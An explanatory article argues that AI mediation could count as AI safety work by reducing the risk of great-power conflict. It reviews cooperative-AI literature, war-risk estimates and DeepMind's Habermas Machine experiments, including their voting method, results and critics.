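# AI mediation and the prevention of catastrophic human conflict

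## What is AI mediation, and why do some AI safety researchers count it as safety work?

AI mediation is the use of artificial intelligence to help people, organisations or governments in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement. The software may draft a text that both sides can endorse, help one side prepare for talks, or search many possible deals for one that leaves everyone better off. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which writes statements for small groups of people who disagree about political questions. Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in October 2024. Some AI safety researchers hope that such tools could also lower the risk of catastrophic conflict, meaning war between major powers, or factional war on a scale that could kill millions or destabilise the control of dangerous technology.

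A discussion group is very different from a nuclear crisis, and researchers who argue that AI mediation is safety work tend to admit this. Most of them came to mediation indirectly, because they worried about how rivalry and panic affect people who control powerful machines.

### The jobs a third party can do

A baker's mixers wake the tenant upstairs at four every morning. Soundproofing the ceiling would cost $1,500. The tenant would pay up to $900 of that rather than move out, and the baker would do the work if the tenant contributed at least $400. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The bargaining range, from $400 to $900, contains every deal that both prefer to no deal. But neither knows the other's figure, and each has a reason to misstate their own. The baker demands $1,200, the tenant offers $100, and they stop speaking.

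An arbitrator would hear both parties and order a binding payment. A mediator can only ask, explain and propose. A facilitator only keeps the conversation orderly and makes sure each side is heard, leaving the terms to the parties. In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes something all might accept. In this dispute, the mediator would learn both figures, reveal neither, and suggest $650. Negotiation support means working for one party, for instance by helping the tenant work out before the meeting that $900 really is the limit.

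A language model can attempt any of these jobs, and people often use "AI mediation" loosely for all of them. An adviser owes the other side nothing, but a mediator is useless unless both sides trust it to keep their secrets and favour neither.

Some agreements involve no bargain. A residents' association split over night-time noise might look for common ground, meaning statements or facts that people on every side accept while still disagreeing on the main question. It might then write a group statement, a short text that its members can jointly endorse. The baker gives up nothing by endorsing a sentence about the value of sleep, but would lose money by accepting $650 for a job that costs $1,500.

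Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official and can produce a signed agreement. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part unofficially, usually alongside outside experts, so they can float ideas their governments may later disown. Track 2 talks are among private citizens, such as academics, clergy and retired officers, who can speak freely because they can't commit anyone to anything. If a mediation tool works well in Track 2, it produces a text that someone must still take to the people who command armies.

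### Reliable weapons in an unreliable world

Most technical AI safety research is about the model itself. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts that research into three familiar problems: making models withstand attacks and rare events, detecting misuse and hidden behaviour, and giving models the right objectives. It adds a fourth, systemic safety, which covers the social and institutional conditions that make AI more or less dangerous. Even a sound model can do great harm if thieves steal it or frightened leaders control it.

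Their precedent is the atomic bomb. They argue that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology but became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. Stephen Clare describes one that involved no faulty weapon in *Great power conflict*, a study for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane made a navigation error near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet commanders sent up fighters, and nuclear-armed American F-102s took off to protect the U-2. The pilot corrected course before the two groups met, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, wrote to President Kennedy demanding to know whether the flight was a provocation.

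Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two kinds of AI tool for leaders in such moments. A forecasting system would estimate the probabilities of geopolitical events. Researchers could test it by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and asking it to predict what came next. An advisory system would recall similar past situations, supply base rates, suggest options and point out overlooked questions. Together, these tools might correct misperceptions and make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues call the approach speculative and warn that leaders might rely too heavily on a good forecasting system, or take more risks because they had one.

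None of this is mediation yet, because a program that shows a president how often radar alarms are false serves only one government. The paper has one sentence on cooperation between parties, which suggests that using machine learning to help people cooperate might one day become a research area. Kennedy and Khrushchev's remedy after the crisis was a direct link rather than an adviser. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, relate that the two leaders set up the "red telephone" system to write to each other because they had found it so hard to communicate and the delays so dangerous.

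### Cooperation as a safety problem

It may seem odd to file better diplomacy under AI safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, defend the indirect route with ideas from engineering. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) Older accident analysis looked for a root cause that set off a chain of events. Newer analysis treats accidents as the product of many factors that feed one another, including competitive pressure, the habits of an organisation and the judgment of the people in charge. The authors write risk as a notional product:

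Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign means only that the terms interact. A chemical company can use milder chemicals, build far from towns, or give its workers protective clothing, and each step reduces a different term. In this scheme, alignment research reduces the hazard a model poses, while systemic safety can reduce all three terms by changing the world in which people use the model.

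Hendrycks and Mazeika list cooperative AI among their systemic projects. They write that cooperation lowers the probability of conflict and makes the world less politically turbulent. They cite no data for this, but the claim needs little, since people who are cooperating are mostly not fighting. The prior assumption that software can bring about cooperation does need evidence. They had in mind AI systems that cooperate with people and with other AI systems, for instance by returning favours or joining forces against an AI that seeks power, rather than a mediator between human enemies. They gave the area the highest marks for importance and neglect and the lowest for tractability, which measures how much progress extra effort would produce, though they described these marks as rough estimates.

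The case for AI that helps people cooperate comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper included tools for human use, such as translation and systems for group decisions. It also included what it called the planner perspective, in which the researcher tries to improve the rules and institutions of a whole population rather than the skill of one agent.

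Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills of cooperation into four. The parties need to understand each other's beliefs and aims, and to communicate, sometimes through mistrust. They also need a way to commit, because otherwise the tenant may pay $650 and never see a builder. Finally, they benefit from institutions, from informal norms up to courts. Mediation mostly helps with understanding and communication, and Dafoe and colleagues name trusted mediators among the advances that might favour honest disclosure over deception. Commitment is harder for a mediator to supply because a mediator, by definition, cannot force anyone to do anything.

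To show how often cooperation is possible, the authors use the simplest games in game theory, in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes. There are 144 such games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Pure conflict, where whatever helps one player hurts the other, is rare. This is encouraging, but these games are mathematical possibilities, and real disputes between states are not a random sample of them. The more useful lesson may be that two enemies who want opposite things about a border can still both want to avoid being bombed.

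Dafoe and colleagues listed disarmament and avoiding nuclear war among cooperation problems with trillions of dollars or millions of lives at stake, but said such problems would not be the field's first focus. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) described more specific uses of AI: machine translation that helps people of different cultures find common ground, mechanisms that reward truthful disclosure, and formal languages for commitments, perhaps even for nuclear disarmament. They noted that nobody had explored these uses in much depth.

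Safety researchers also care about mediation because alignment, in the usual sense, makes an AI system do what its owner wants, and two owners may want incompatible things. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) state that aligning AI agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Successful alignment could leave two hostile governments each with an obedient and very capable AI system. Much recent work in cooperative AI, including their report, deals mainly with failures among AI agents, so mediation between human adversaries remains a small part of the field.

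### War as a cause of other disasters

The argument also depends on great-power war being worth a safety researcher's time. The concern is partly about the war itself and partly about war, or the fear of it, as a risk factor (something that raises the chance of other catastrophes).

The Cold War shows how this can happen without a direct battle between the powers. Clare notes that the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect AI to follow the same pattern, because great-power conflict gives states a reason to "search the darkest corners of technology" for weapons. A government that fears defeat will also be less patient with safety tests.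 Clarke and Whittlestone add that conflict erodes the trust countries need to deal with any other global danger.

Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and regards anything from 10 to 50 per cent as reasonable for the coming decades. Clare starts from a crude model. Over the past 500 years about two great-power wars have broken out per century, or 2 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one in the next 80 years would be about 80 per cent. Nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy are among the reasons to go lower. But under the same model there was a 20 per cent chance of going 80 years without such a war, as the world has since 1945, so the long peace might be luck. Clare's best guess for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century is between 0.05 and 2 per cent. Clare made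 these estimates after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In March 2020, Wiblin and colleagues reported Toby Ord's view that wars between great powers add over one percentage point to the existential risk humanity faces over the next hundred years, out of a total he put at one in six. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had since risen because of the invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

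These estimates are the judgments of informed people, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. They still explain why a researcher might pursue work that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that great-power war accounts for one percentage point of existential risk and that mediation tools removed a hundredth of that. Existential risk would fall by one chance in 10,000, which is about Ord's estimate of the risk from all natural dangers over a century. However, the same calculation can make any unlikely project look worthwhile, and the benefit is zero if the tools have no effect.

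Clare writes that most wars have not started by accident, and that the next great-power war is more likely to follow from a leader's deliberate choice. A tool that clears up misunderstandings, such as one that would have calmed the U-2 affair, therefore addresses only the less likely route to war. To prevent a deliberate war, a mediator would have to change what a leader can get without fighting, or what the leader thinks they can get, and that depends on why the parties are in conflict.

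### A deal that rivals might need

The most direct proposal for AI negotiation between rivals is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt for Forethought, a research group focused on the transition to advanced AI. They suggest that automated negotiation could help AI laboratories and nations find, and commit to, alternatives to racing. They argue that negotiators often miss the best available deal when time is short, many parties are involved, or nobody can share information openly. An AI system could examine a very large range of possible agreements and estimate what each coalition would think of them. It might also process each side's secrets without disclosing them, if designers can make such a system trustworthy. The essay pairs negotiation with verification because in some cases every party would welcome an agreement if it could trust the others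 to keep it.

Timing is central to their case. AI is advancing so fast that building a tool a few months sooner could decide whether it arrives before the danger it is meant to reduce. They do not expect anyone to bring a useful tool forward by decades, because the market will eventually produce it anyway. People can also build such tools without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires a consensus. For these reasons, they think around 30 per cent of people in the existential-risk field should work on speeding up helpful AI applications of all kinds. Their essay is about strategy and includes no trial of a negotiating system.

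In 2026, people building advanced AI began to ask for roughly this sort of deal. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

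A mediator would recognise the position of an AI laboratory that is willing to slow down if its rivals do but afraid to slow down alone. Such a laboratory also has reasons to hide how long a delay it could bear. A patient third party might also help the companies settle a dispute over terms. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Within days, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. AI might be good at finding a better measure. Preventing cheating on it would be a separate task, as would bringing in governments that distrust each other more than the companies do.

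Outsiders may also object to the deal. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Dafoe and colleagues had anticipated the general problem that cooperation, which by definition benefits those who cooperate, may harm the people they leave out. Firms that agree to compete less, for example, are often called a cartel.

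### Would the research make AI more dangerous?

The standing objection to this work is that an AI system good at settling disputes would have to be good at reasoning, planning and reading people, so research on it would hasten the capabilities that safety researchers fear. Hendrycks and Mazeika take the general form of this objection seriously and call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They argue that if a researcher improves a model's score on a safety test merely by making the whole model more intelligent, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because intelligence can serve good or bad ends. They want researchers to measure general ability alongside the safety goal and show that the balance between the two has improved, and they explicitly apply this condition to cooperative AI. They also advise safety researchers to let the rest of the field advance general ability and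 to use the results once they exist.

That advice has become easy to follow for mediation. Current general-purpose models already write and reason well enough to draft a compromise, so much of the remaining work is deciding who speaks to the model, what it keeps secret, and how the parties vote on its drafts. This work adds little to a model's general intelligence. Forethought recommends benchmarks for negotiation, but these and negotiation training data are different because a developer could use them just as well to train an agent that bargains hard for a paying client.

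Misuse seems to me the heavier of the two worries.

The skills a good mediator needs, such as understanding others, communicating with them and making credible commitments, can also be used for manipulation, including deception and extortion. An employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, acknowledges this in *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, but argues that others are developing these abilities anyway, and that the field should study them and try to advance the helpful uses ahead of the harmful ones. Whether anyone can do so is unsettled, and the foundation invites research on the question.

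Dafoe and colleagues offer a fuller defence. They hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on the whole. Cooperation benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, as when two chess players take the same lessons. They add that larger cooperative groups have generally done better in history than small parasitic ones. The argument about coercion is strongest for threats that only transfer money. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, which may seem less reassuring after the U-2 affair. The case also depends on the gains being widely shared, and a mediator that both sides use meets that condition better than an adviser that only one side can afford.

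### What would have to be true

The hope that AI mediation could help to prevent catastrophic conflict is really several claims joined end to end, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for them all. Suppose there are six, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of holding if those before it hold. Then the whole chain holds about 12 per cent of the time. Some uses need only part of the chain, since a forecasting tool might prevent a false alarm without anybody endorsing a statement. For mediation between enemies, though, these are the links:

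1. AI can find statements that people who disagree will endorse. Experiments can test this by setting its drafts against those of human mediators.
2. It still works when the people are enemies. Volunteers who differ over a tax have not usually lost relatives to one another, so the test has to come from divided societies and live conflicts.
3. The method extends from statements to bargains, in which each side gives something up and has a reason to bluff.
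4. The causes of war are ones that a mediator can affect. A mediator may help where the parties misjudge each other. Where one side expects to grow stronger and nothing can stop it from breaking the deal later, a better draft changes little. The record of human mediation is evidence here.
5. Those with power accept the result. A text that delights forty citizens or a room of retired generals has to survive the leaders, armed factions and publics who were not there.
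6. The gains exceed the misuse. The same tools could help a government to deceive an opponent, stall for time while it rearms, or draw out secrets under cover of neutrality, and a fair test would count those cases along with the agreements.

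## How does DeepMind's Habermas Machine find common ground, and what did its experiments show?

The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Its users communicate only with the software, not with one another, which makes it a caucus mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the machine with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They provide the fullest evidence so far that AI can write statements that people who disagree will endorse.

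### From private opinions to a group statement

In a session of about an hour, a group of usually five people worked through three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, members had five minutes to write down in private what they thought and why. The software sent back several group statements. Members rated how strongly they agreed with each one and how good its argument was, then ranked them, and the winner of this vote became the group's draft. Members then wrote private critiques of the draft. The software used the opinions, the draft and the critiques to produce new statements, and the group voted again. Finally, each member chose between the first winner and the revised one. The cycle of critique and revision could be repeated, but the experiments ran it only once.

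Two language models do the work, both adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla. The larger one reads everybody's opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated as high in quality. The smaller one, the personalised reward model, reads one member's opinion next to one candidate and produces a score for how much that member is likely to agree. It learned from the rankings of earlier participants through a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

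P(member prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

If x scores one point higher than y, the predicted chance that this member prefers x is about 73 per cent. The software uses the scores to predict how each member would rank all 16 candidates. It then simulates an election with those rankings as the ballots, and the group sees only the winner. The software repeats the whole procedure for each further statement it shows the group.

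### A small election

Suppose that five people are discussing the voting age and that the model has drafted only three candidates:

- A: Lower the voting age to 16 now, because people of that age can work and pay tax.
- B: Teach more politics in schools, and let 16-year-olds vote in local elections first.
- C: Keep the voting age at 18, but teach more politics in schools.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

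| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | B | A | C |
| Dan | C | B | A |
| Eve | C | B | A |

The software compares the candidates two at a time:

| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | Chloe, Dan, Eve | Asha, Ben | B wins 3–2 |
| B against C | Asha, Ben, Chloe | Dan, Eve | B wins 3–2 |
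| A against C | Asha, Ben, Chloe | Dan, Eve | A wins 3–2 |

B wins the election, although only Chloe ranked it first. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between A and C and eliminated B, the compromise.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. There may not be one. In a group of nine, for example, A could beat B by 7–2, B could beat C by 6–3, and C could beat A by 5–4. The method then compares chains of wins, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 7, and the chain from B back to A through C has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above B and wins.

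The researchers chose a rule of this kind because a language model that drafts 16 statements will often write much the same thing twice. If only first choices counted, two near-copies would divide their supporters and might both lose. The Schulze method is clone-proof, meaning near-copies don't split the vote. If a second version of B were added to the election above, both versions would beat A and C by 3–2, so the group would still get one of them.

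A ranked ballot can't show that a voter finds an option unacceptable. Dan and Eve rank B above A, but they may find both intolerable. Their ballots don't include reservation values like those of the baker and the tenant. The rule also ignores which side each person is on, so in a group with four people from one side and one from the other, the four can win every contest. Bridging-based ranking, which mediators have tried in dialogues between Israelis and Palestinians, instead considers how well a statement does in each opposing camp.

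### Why rankings replaced scores

An earlier version worked without an election. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also generated 16 candidates and predicted how much each member would agree with them. They then combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a formula that economists use to turn individual well-being into one number for a group. For n members with predicted agreement u₁ to uₙ, it is:

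W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1, W is the geometric mean, the nth root of the n scores multiplied together. As α grows towards infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group, so only the unhappiest member counts, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

These rules can favour different statements. If four members rate one statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate a blander one 5, the average favours the first by 5.8 to 5. The Rawlsian rule favours the blander one by 5 to 1, and so does the geometric mean, by 5 to about 4.7. But Bakker and colleagues compared the rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. Statements that the software picked for their average appeal also did better with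 the strongest dissenters. That is a little surprising, and it may not hold for a question on which one member's loss is another's gain.

Participants preferred the 2022 system's statements to those of the same model with only a written prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. They also preferred its best statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time, although those opinions were easier to beat because nobody had written them to win agreement. When a group was split at the start, one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every member in 40.8 per cent of rounds.

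Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the model was using the opinions or just writing pleasant prose. For some statements, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. The excluded members agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same, so the text did depend on what people had written.

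Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain why the later system switched to rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it rewards members who exaggerate how strongly they feel. Rankings remove the advantage of exaggerating, but members can still have other reasons to misreport their preferences. The paper also reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win endorsement for its statements. The specially trained reward model, though small and old, did better than a large general-purpose model. That comparison dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how today's general-purpose models would do.

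### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediator read the other five members' opinions and wrote a group statement. The five then compared that statement with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

This result does not show that AI has overtaken professional mediators, because the human mediators were members of the public with some training in writing group statements. They had a reason to try hard, since they earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, and the bonuses could add up to about half their basic pay. But they worked without a critique round, so they never learned what the group disliked about a draft, whereas a professional would usually expect to spend much of the time asking questions.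 The experiment compared two ways of writing a paragraph from five other paragraphs, and the amateurs won nearly half the contests.

Part of the machine's lead came from length. Its statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the human mediators, and participants tended to like longer ones. The researchers had tried to get the mediators to write more, and when they adjusted for length, members still agreed more strongly with the machine's text. A panel of 155 people who had taken no part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The summary at the front of the article lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which that last result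 doesn't fully support.

The machine's speed may matter more than its 12-point margin, since it took seconds and the humans took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues play down the idea of superhuman mediation and stress how cheaply the method could reach more people.

In three further cohorts, members preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the critiques, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine did not always receive them. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

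### Did anyone change their mind?

The researchers had trained the machine only to produce statements that people would endorse. To see whether groups also ended up less divided, they asked members before and after each session where they stood on the questions. They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

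Across the three main cohorts, which included 1,692 people, group agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. This larger rise is compatible with the smaller average one, because one person switching sides in a 4–1 group makes the group unanimous and raises its agreement by 40 points. If that happened in one group in five and nobody else moved, average agreement would rise by eight points. Members said that their view had not changed at all after 60 per cent of rounds and that it had moved closer to the group's after 30 per cent.

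The effect was modest, but the experiments included a good control for it. Another 372 people rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statements, and their agreement did not change. Reading the other side's opinions was therefore not enough to increase agreement. However, no group simply talked the question over, so the experiments can't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation with a competent chair.

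In rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the groups converged by a similar amount. The researchers had not planned this exploratory analysis in advance, but it suggests that the benefit comes from having a good common text, whether a person or a machine writes it.

### What happened to the minority

A mediator that aims for the widest approval might just write down what the majority thinks. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts each text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "no" and those for a plain "yes", then measured where every opinion and group statement fell along it. This is a rough measure, since an opinion's position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with its writer's answer on a rating scale.

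Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. People in the minority presumably complained about the draft, and the revised statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.36, slightly more than their share of the group. On a line with the minority's opinions at −1 and the majority's at +1, a typical statement would have moved from +0.42 (0.71 − 0.29) to +0.28.

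Although the text shifted towards the dissenters, the members themselves tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. People may give ground once they feel heard, but a well-written paragraph in the name of the whole group may also put subtle pressure on those who disagree. The researchers found no sign that groups which saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure in the surveys afterwards.

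### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members of citizens' assemblies by lottery. It recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Unlike most real citizens' assemblies, this one heard no expert evidence.

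Group agreement rose again, much as it had before. Because all the groups had discussed the same subjects, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easing entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for encouraging national pride (42 to 57 per cent), raising the minimum wage (77 to 85) and reaching net zero emissions (75 to 80). Opinion moved slightly against universal free childcare, but the change could easily be due to chance.

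Participants' views on Brexit did not shift. Of the nine questions, this was the one on which people had spent years sorting themselves into camps, and the closest the study came to a conflict of identity. At a public talk in Boston in February 2025, Tessler acknowledged that the method had generally produced small but significant shifts, though it had left views on deeply entrenched issues largely unchanged, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

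The Brexit result does not rule out common ground, because a group can endorse a common statement without anybody switching sides. Leavers and Remainers might agree that the referendum campaign was badly informed, or that small exporters need help with paperwork. Mediators between enemies rarely try to convert them either. But the result does not support the hope that AI mediation will soften hostile opinion, and Brexit is a mild dispute compared with a civil war.

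### What an endorsement is worth

Participants endorsed a statement by choosing a point on a scale. They didn't have to give up money or territory, or defend the statement to angry friends. The researchers asked about positions right after each session, so the data can't show whether the new views lasted a month. A ceasefire has to last longer than that, among people who have strong reasons to look for violations.

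The participants were also unusually easy to mediate between. They were strangers with no history of harm between them. The researchers had asked a language model for 10,000 questions and removed about half after reviewing them for safety, ethics, clarity and the likelihood of a varied discussion. They wanted to limit the risk of offensive comments. Bakker and colleagues had likewise filtered out questions they thought likely to elicit extremist views or discriminatory language. This filtering was a reasonable way to protect the volunteers, but it also means that the machine has little record with the kinds of questions that lead people to kill each other.

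The participants also had no reason to cheat. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes members report their views sincerely. They ask whether people would still take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, and whether the machine could keep enough trust to withstand a political fight over its results. They warn that someone who used it repeatedly might learn to manipulate the outcome without understanding how it works, and they call for researchers to deliberately try to break it. The machine also cannot check facts, so if all five members believe a false rumour about the other side's army, the group statement may well repeat it.

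### The critics

*Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a Policy Forum article by the political scientists Nyhan and Titiunik, appeared in the same issue of *Science*. Its title is a fair objection to any project that ends with a statement. Three-quarters of the virtual assembly came to favour a smaller prison population, but no minister was obliged to act on it. Tessler and colleagues do not really dispute this. In 2026 they describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people may reject, and as material for further discussion rather than binding policy.

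Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, made a different complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM. Sætra accepts the statistics but denies that the procedure counts as deliberation. If people made policy by typing to a machine in sealed pods, Sætra argues, they would miss the friction through which citizens come to understand what others care about and why. The study did not measure whether participants trusted, respected or understood one another better afterwards. Without those improvements, Sætra writes, the machine may create only "the illusion of consensus".

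*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a philosophical version of this criticism by Volpe, who argues that the machine's design rests on a misreading of Habermas. On Volpe's account, Habermas treated consensus as something that the right sort of discussion presupposes, not as a goal to steer it towards, so software that optimises for agreement reverses his theory. Whether or not Volpe is right about Habermas, a system with that goal could learn to smooth over a disagreement that people need to have.

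The developers have conceded much of this. At the Boston talk, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested hybrids that keep some direct contact between people. The original article had already argued that a statement can record both where the group agrees and where it differs, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. The 2026 paper adds that conflict resolution may depend on trust and empathy more than other kinds of deliberation do. Tessler and colleagues think only experiments can settle whether an agreement can last without trust and empathy.

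For a dispute between enemies, I would give more weight to Sætra's point about the missing measurement of trust than to the one about sealed pods. Enemies who sign a text but trust each other no more than before are not obviously safer. Sealed pods are a strange way to run a democracy, but they are fairly close to how hostile governments often negotiate, with an intermediary carrying messages between parties who refuse to share a room.

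People may also approve of a statement because a computer wrote it. Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm produced the statements. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that the machine's apparent objectivity affected how participants judged it. Its designers chose how to rank candidate statements and how to tune the models, and someone who overlooks those choices may trust the machine for bad reasons. A simple experiment could test for this effect by showing people identical statements, some labelled as human work and some as a machine's, and comparing the ratings.

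Outside the laboratory, the AI label seems to put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found an "AI penalty". People were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. This can be consistent with the laboratory results, since people who dislike the idea will mostly not volunteer for a study of it. In a real conflict, a mediator also has to work with the factions that are uncomfortable with AI.

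### Can the method grow?

The main argument for automating mediation is that it could serve groups far larger than five people. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues present this as an answer to a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Democracies, he argued, want three things that are hard to have together: participation by as many people as possible, equality among them, and careful deliberation. A referendum offers participation and equality but little deliberation. A citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation, but only to a few hundred people. An open internet forum lets anybody join and argue, but organised groups and people with time to spare soon dominate it.

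AI mediation might ease the conflict because software can process a thousand opinions and give each one an equal vote. Tessler and colleagues caution that the votes may not be equal, because the reward model votes for members by predicting their rankings, and its predictions may be wrong for people who write in a dialect or express themselves poorly. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct the errors.

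A statement that a thousand people can accept may have almost no content. It is also hard to check, since few readers would notice if the software had invented an opinion or ignored fifty. The proposed remedy is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, merge those statements in groups of ten, then merge the ten results. People could inspect the text at every layer.

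No experiment has yet shown that this preserves what the small groups agreed, and it could erase a minority's objections. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents object to a plan, three at each table of ten, and every table's statement leans towards the plan, if only slightly. At the next layer, the machine would combine 100 statements that all lean the same way, because the objectors have no table of their own. If the same 300 people sat together, they would fill 30 tables. Electoral districts can erase a scattered minority in the same way, and in a divided country people would fight over the seating plan.

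*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces a short list of statements, called a slate, instead of a single statement. The slate represents different opinions in proportion to their support, so with 100 people and five statements, each statement stands for 20 people. The software uses a language model to find the statement that 20 people would rate most highly as an expression of their view, assigns it to them, and repeats the search among those who remain.

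The method's attraction is a mathematical guarantee, called balanced justified representation, that no sizeable group with a shared view goes completely unheard. If some possible statement would satisfy every member of a group of at least 20 of the 100 people to a certain level, then at least one member must be assigned a statement that satisfies them to that level. The proof assumes that the language model answers perfectly, which no model does. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), extends the guarantees to answers that are only nearly optimal.

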